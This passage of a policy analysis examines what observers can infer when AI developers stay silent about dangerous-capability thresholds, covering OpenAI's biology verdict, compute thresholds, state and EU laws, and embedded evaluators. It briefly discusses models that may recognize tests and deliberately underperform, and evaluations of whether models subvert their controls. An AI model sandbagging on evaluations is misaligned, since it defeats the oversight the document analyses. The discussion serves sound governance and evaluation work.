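p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − e))

Silence does not change observers' estimate of the probability that a threshold has been crossed if the developer is as likely to declare a crossing that has occurred (d) as to prove that a safe model is safe (e). Silence lowers the estimate if d is greater than e and raises it if d is smaller. Suppose the prior estimate is 40%. If the developer declares 90% of crossings and proves the safety of 50% of its safe models, silence lowers the estimate to 12%. If it declares only 30% of crossings but proves the safety of 60% of its safe models, silence raises the estimate to 54%.

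Silence can become stronger evidence that a model has crossed a threshold as time passes, because the developer has had longer to gather evidence that it hasn't. Suppose a developer never declares a crossing, but has a 20% chance each month of convincingly showing that a model below the threshold is safe. A 40% prior probability that the model has crossed the threshold then rises to 45% after one month of silence and 72% after six. "We are still testing" is therefore a much less convincing explanation six months after a model is finished than it is at first.

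For most capability thresholds, e is probably low, because failed attempts can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Observers should therefore rarely follow the 1981 argument and assume the worst. But a developer can easily publish a list of its tests, the scores and the reasons for its verdict. If a developer that normally does this releases a major model without publishing any of these, observers have good reason to raise their estimate.

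Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in laboratory experiments whether people are skeptical enough of silence. In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then responded. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so receivers had good reason to treat silence as bad news. Many receivers were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would respond, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

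In the capability example, if observers draw no conclusion from silence and keep expecting a capability of 0.5, every developer with results above 0.5 will hide them. If 75% of developers have results, the silent models will then have an average capability of 0.65, which observers will underestimate by 0.15. Developers that anticipate this mistake have less reason to publish.

Governments and large customers may be more skeptical than the participants in a laboratory game, because they have more at stake and can hire experts. But they get little of the feedback that Jin and colleagues found important. A participant in a repeated game can soon learn what a silent sender was hiding, while an observer of AI developers may never learn whether a model had crossed a threshold without its developer saying so.

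### OpenAI's undeclared threshold in biology

By early December 2026, OpenAI had declared its Critical threshold crossed in cybersecurity but not in biology. Under its 2025 framework, a model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human intervention.

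OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) states in the summary of its biology verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, and leaves readers to infer that the model is below Critical. Observers cannot attribute this silence to a lack of testing, because the card has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels. In September, OpenAI had treated Astra as High only as a precaution. The new wording reads as a finding, although Mowshowitz notes that results on the High-level tests got slightly worse. OpenAI's firmer verdict must therefore rest on something other than higher scores on those tests.

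Mowshowitz sees small net progress on the Critical-level tests and doubts that the model deserves the higher rating, but is "not so confident" that it doesn't. One worry is that the model may recognize tests and hold back. Observers would expect a slight fall in scores if the model had not improved, but deliberate underperformance could also cause one.

OpenAI has added tests that come closer to real research. Turner (2026) quotes its descriptions of several in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well the model estimates whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new computational methods in biology, and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In another evaluation, Sequitur Research asked Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in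 a simulated laboratory and to design checks on its own work. This test is the most relevant to the criterion about working without human intervention, but success in a simulation wouldn't show that the model could manage real equipment. OpenAI calls all three exploratory, and Bio-Probe's 21 results are too few to detect a modest improvement reliably.

Outside evidence partly supports OpenAI's verdict. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capabilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The versions it tested included one without biological safeguards, so refusals are less likely to have hidden what the model could do. Its public summary appeared on December 2, so outsiders could not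 use it to check OpenAI's verdict for the first 15 days after the release.

SecureBio also found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This shows that outsiders can find problems before release and get them fixed, but the finding concerns the safeguards and isn't evidence that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

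SecureBio's finding of no distinct jump is relative to a model's predecessors. If GPT-6 Astra had already crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold undetected, a similar successor would have crossed it too. The finding is therefore better evidence that the danger has not suddenly grown than that it is below the threshold.

As a rough illustration, suppose an observer initially gave a 20% probability that GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in biology. OpenAI's record in cybersecurity suggests that it does declare some crossings. But the rate is probably lower in biology, because a working exploit proves a dangerous ability in cybersecurity and nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology. If OpenAI would declare 60% of actual crossings in biology, its silence lowers the observer's estimate to 9%. If SecureBio's finding is half as likely for a model that has crossed as for one that has not, the estimate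 falls to about 5%. That second step is valid only if OpenAI's and SecureBio's tests don't share a weakness, such as failing to detect a model that deliberately underperforms.

The observer can conclude that OpenAI looked for Critical abilities in GPT-6.2 Astra and did not find enough to declare them. The observer can also reasonably think that the model is not dramatically more dangerous in biology than its predecessor. This does not mean that every OpenAI model is below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-sciences model separately, with its own tests on subjects such as protein function and how coronaviruses enter cells, and neither card shows what an unreleased model can do.

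If OpenAI has not declared a threshold crossed, that does not show that the threshold is far away, or that the lack of a declaration about the next model will be equally reassuring. Even a 5% chance of a model crossing the threshold may be too high to ignore, given the scale of the harms that OpenAI's framework covers. A government could reasonably start preparing for such a model without waiting for OpenAI to declare that the threshold has been crossed.

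## Thresholds set or checked by someone other than the developer

A government that doesn't want to depend on a developer's alarm can set its own threshold, make developers keep to theirs, act on private information, or rely on outsiders who check the developer's verdict. These options remove different parts of the alarm rule from the developer's control.

### Lines drawn in computing power

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which make it a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below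 the threshold as a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations, and they apply their main duties only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Outsiders can check training compute fairly easily. If they know a developer ran 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they can work out that it reached 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, so a compute threshold can trigger a warning before the model exists.

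Compute is a poor measure of danger, however. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, better algorithms triple what a developer gets out of each operation. At that pace, lawmakers would have to lower a threshold of 10^25 operations to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to keep it at the same level of capability. But developers also spend more on training every year, so lawmakers are more likely to face pressure to raise the threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while working on a task, which can make the model much more capable. The revenue test is unrelated to danger. It spares small companies paperwork, even if one of them builds a dangerous model.

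An invented example shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for a threshold that outsiders can check. Suppose 20 models out of 100 are dangerous. 40 models cross a compute threshold, including 16 of the dangerous ones, and nobody can hide a crossing. If observers act against all 40, they intervene needlessly 24 times and miss four dangerous models. If a missed dangerous model counts four times as much as a needless intervention, the loss is 24 + (4 × 4) = 40. Now suppose that only the 20 dangerous models cross a capability threshold, but only the developer can check it and declares a fraction d of the crossings. There are no false alarms, and the loss is 80 × (1 − d), so the capability threshold is better if the developer declares more than half of its dangerous models.

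Lawmakers can avoid part of this trade-off by using compute to decide which developers must test their models, and then using capability to interpret the results. Frontier models are now presumably all well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so crossing it is little evidence of how dangerous a model is, but it still determines which developers have legal duties.

Governments can also change or revoke their thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. New York changed its test before its law took effect. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power,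 and later amendments replaced this with the revenue test.

Changing the EU's threshold takes longer. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states and adopt a delegated act, which takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Putting a threshold into law largely prevents the silent revision that is open to a company, because changes to the law have to be public. How well it prevents unilateral revision depends on the kind of law, since one person could revoke the American order, but either the Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's change.

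### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California and New York let developers define their own capability thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess those thresholds, and to comply with it. New York's law follows the same model and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show it meets the AI Act's requirements for models with systemic risk.

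| Rule | When the developer changes its framework | When it breaks its framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | It publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
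| EU Code of Practice | It gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days, with a changelog of how and why it changed | The Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it has also broken the AI Act |

These laws mainly address overrides, since a developer that ignores its own verdict now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. But it still weighs that penalty against the cost of the duty. If the duty costs $100 million, a single $1 million fine under California's law makes almost no difference, even when discovery is certain. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which would outweigh that cost by itself if the chance of discovery were above 17%. California's law therefore depends more on the lawsuits and bad publicity that a violation could bring.

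The laws do much less to limit how developers revise their thresholds. A developer in California can apparently loosen a threshold today, exempt a model that is about to cross it, and explain the change up to 30 days later. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect. Zhu argues that the justification also doesn't have to identify every change. A developer that can no longer ignore its rule has more reason to loosen it.

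SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This makes a developer's explicit denial that a threshold has been crossed somewhat more credible. The law adds less credibility to silence, because a developer that says nothing about a threshold makes no statement that could be false.

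OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU, and keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate description of its own approach. The promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development when they are acceptable. It is therefore unclear whether California's rules on revisions would apply if OpenAI weakened its promise to halt. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

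Legal requirements have still changed which harms OpenAI covers. The governance framework covers harms that involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the scale of harm in the Preparedness Framework. It also includes harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion category OpenAI dropped in 2025. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it.

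The EU's Code has an unusual rule that could keep developers from running out of thresholds. A developer that uses tiers to judge a risk must include at least one tier higher than any its model has reached. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the wording of the top one matches the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. OpenAI would presumably have to add a fourth tier to keep complying. Without one, observers could not learn from a later alarm that a model had become much more dangerous than Astra.

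Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor could catch an override that people outside the company would otherwise not learn about. But an annual audit might come many months after a model's release, and an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework cannot object that the threshold is too high.

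### An alarm with a secret rule

The US government has also acted against particular models without publishing a threshold. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts these decisions and describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order says that it creates no licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

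Observers can still learn something from an intervention without knowing the rule behind it, but they have to allow for other motives, such as trade policy or a dispute with the company. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being dangerous. An authority concerned only with danger would act against 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, while one with unrelated motives would act against 20% of each.

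| What observers believe about the authority | Chance of danger if it acts | Chance of danger if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It is concerned only with danger | 91% | 12% |
| Both kinds of motive are equally likely | 73% | 28% |
| Its motives are unrelated to danger | 40% | 40% |

The secrecy deprives observers of more information when the authority does nothing than when it intervenes. In the middle case, an intervention still suggests danger, but inaction no longer brings the probability of danger below the 20% that observers in the earlier examples would tolerate. The end of an intervention is even harder to interpret. When Anthropic's models came back after 19 days, the government might have decided that better safeguards had removed the danger, that there had never been much danger, or that the restriction was too costly.

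If a government keeps its threshold secret, a developer can't design a model to fall just below it, and officials can respond to a danger that no published threshold covers. The government also doesn't pay for the safeguards or lose the sales, so it has less reason than the developer to suppress an alarm. But nobody can catch the government breaking a rule it never announced, and it doesn't gain the credibility that would come from a long record of following a public rule.

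### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors can check a developer's verdict without replacing its threshold. How much observers learn depends on what the assessors may see and publish. METR's terms varied a good deal during 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved any nonpublic information that METR disclosed. They also had what METR calls a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company leave without METR announcing it. METR says its reliance on good working relationships with companies influenced the design. The option could mislead observers, because the company with the most worrying results would have the strongest reason to leave.

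Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not censor the review, but observers can't tell what would have happened to a harsher one.

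If a developer can veto an assessor's findings, the assessor's silence may be no evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 40 of 100 models are dangerous and the developer declares half of those 40. Of the 80 undeclared models, 20 are dangerous, or 25%. If an assessor finds half of those 20 and publishes the findings, 14% of the models that neither party has flagged are dangerous. If the developer would veto every such finding, the figure stays at 25%. If the assessor can publish freely but can examine only a quarter of the models, the figure is about 23%.

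Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic argues that publishing all its evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so the best substitute is an outsider who sees the evidence and publishes conclusions.

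METR's two November reports on automated research, from work that began before this announcement, show how such a compromise can turn out. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, which covers nearly everything an assessor inside a company sees. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but observers largely had to take those conclusions on trust.

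This arrangement reduces the problems of overridden verdicts and private tests, because someone other than the developer sees the results and can disagree in public. Anthropic still defines the threshold, makes the official determination and decides what to do next. It can also withdraw the access it promised. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people in that position.

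Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The evaluators have less authority, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access but a bank can't remove its supervisor. If Anthropic did so publicly, however, observers would treat that as an alarm, which makes the power to revoke access less useful than it seems. This holds only if METR is free to announce that its access has ended and explain why.

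OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of the promise. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cites an accord with the White House but omits Altman's pledge.

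The assessors are looking at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so most of this work won't directly check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. The review could still reveal whether a model recognizes tests or holds back on them, which would affect how far observers can trust a developer's claim that the model hasn't crossed a threshold.

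Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of their evaluation agreement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six evaluators would investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The project was to cover training, evaluations and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4 Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the full scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

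Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right may matter more than a few extra weeks of access. If Apollo had to stay silent about the limits, observers might be reassured by a report with no alarming findings even if the assessors had hardly been able to look.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make standardized claims that an assessor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Even with better access, an assessor would have to exercise the same kind of judgment as the developer. Observers gain a valuable second opinion from someone with different incentives, but they still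 can't check the reasoning if the evidence stays secret.

### One threshold for every developer

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum threshold for each danger and a shared way to measure it. Developers could still set stricter thresholds. They now describe similar dangers differently and often rely on private tests, so a company can claim to match its competitors' safety commitments while using a weaker threshold, which puts pressure on the others to weaken theirs. A common minimum would reveal such differences and let auditors apply the same standard to every developer.

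For misuse, the proposal measures danger by expected harm. The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm attributable to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all kinds of attack. An attack usually has several stages that must all succeed, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, and small improvements add up quickly. If AI raises the chance from 50% to 70% at each of three stages, P goes from 12.5% to about 34%.

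Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million in harm. Without AI, the expected harm is $125 million. If AI improves the three stages as above and increases the number of attempts to 1,500, the expected harm is about $515 million, so AI adds $390 million. The proposal then multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 if the developer releases the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. If the factor for restricted access were 0.2, the added harm would be $78 million. With a limit of $200 million, the same model would cross the threshold after a public release but not after a restricted one.

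This makes sense for deciding how to release a model, but it changes what observers can infer from silence. A model might be very capable and stay below the limit only because access to it is restricted. If someone stole it or the developer misused it internally, the estimate for restricted access would no longer apply. Observers who care about those dangers would still need to know how capable the model is, separately from how it is released.

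The proposal reaches different conclusions about cybersecurity, biology and automated AI research. In cybersecurity, according to the proposal, OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum looks feasible. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which dropped its undeveloped cyber category in February 2026. In biology, the evidence is too thin to support a number. For automated AI research, the proposed threshold is based on the rate of progress instead of expected harm. Applying it would require measuring progress, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a model breaks that trend. According to the proposal, such a threshold would cover the language of all three companies.

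An obvious objection is that the numbers are so uncertain that the limit could be set almost anywhere. The estimate of global harm from cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, but its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. The proposal presents its figures for success rates, attack volumes and release conditions as illustrations to be replaced with better evidence. A threshold for automated research avoids the problem of estimating harm, but METR's wide range for the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that a shared definition wouldn't settle a close case either. Publishing the assumptions would still be better than relying on a holistic judgment, because critics could see which assumption a verdict depended on.

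A common threshold would also make it easier to check whether developers sound alarms as often as they should. In the earlier example with alarms for a quarter of models, observers needed eleven assessments in a row without an alarm before they had good reason for suspicion. A developer that assesses three major models a year would take almost four years to complete that many. Five such developers with the same threshold would take about nine months, although observers still couldn't tell which of the five was hiding something. But five developers using the same tests would have the same blind spots, so the absence of alarms from all five would be less reassuring than it appeared.

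Developers might also treat the minimum as the standard. A company with a stricter threshold bears extra costs that its competitors avoid, and those costs will be harder to defend once everyone accepts the minimum as responsible practice. Whether the minimum raises or lowers safety overall depends on how it compares with what developers would have done on their own. The proposal recognizes that the minimum would bind nobody until some authority could audit and penalize developers.

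If an outside authority set the threshold, no developer could loosen it just before its own model crossed it. Correcting an honest mistake would also take longer, which is a serious drawback for early definitions. It would therefore make sense to start with the lower level in cybersecurity, where developers' definitions already overlap, and to wait for better evidence before setting a common number in biology.
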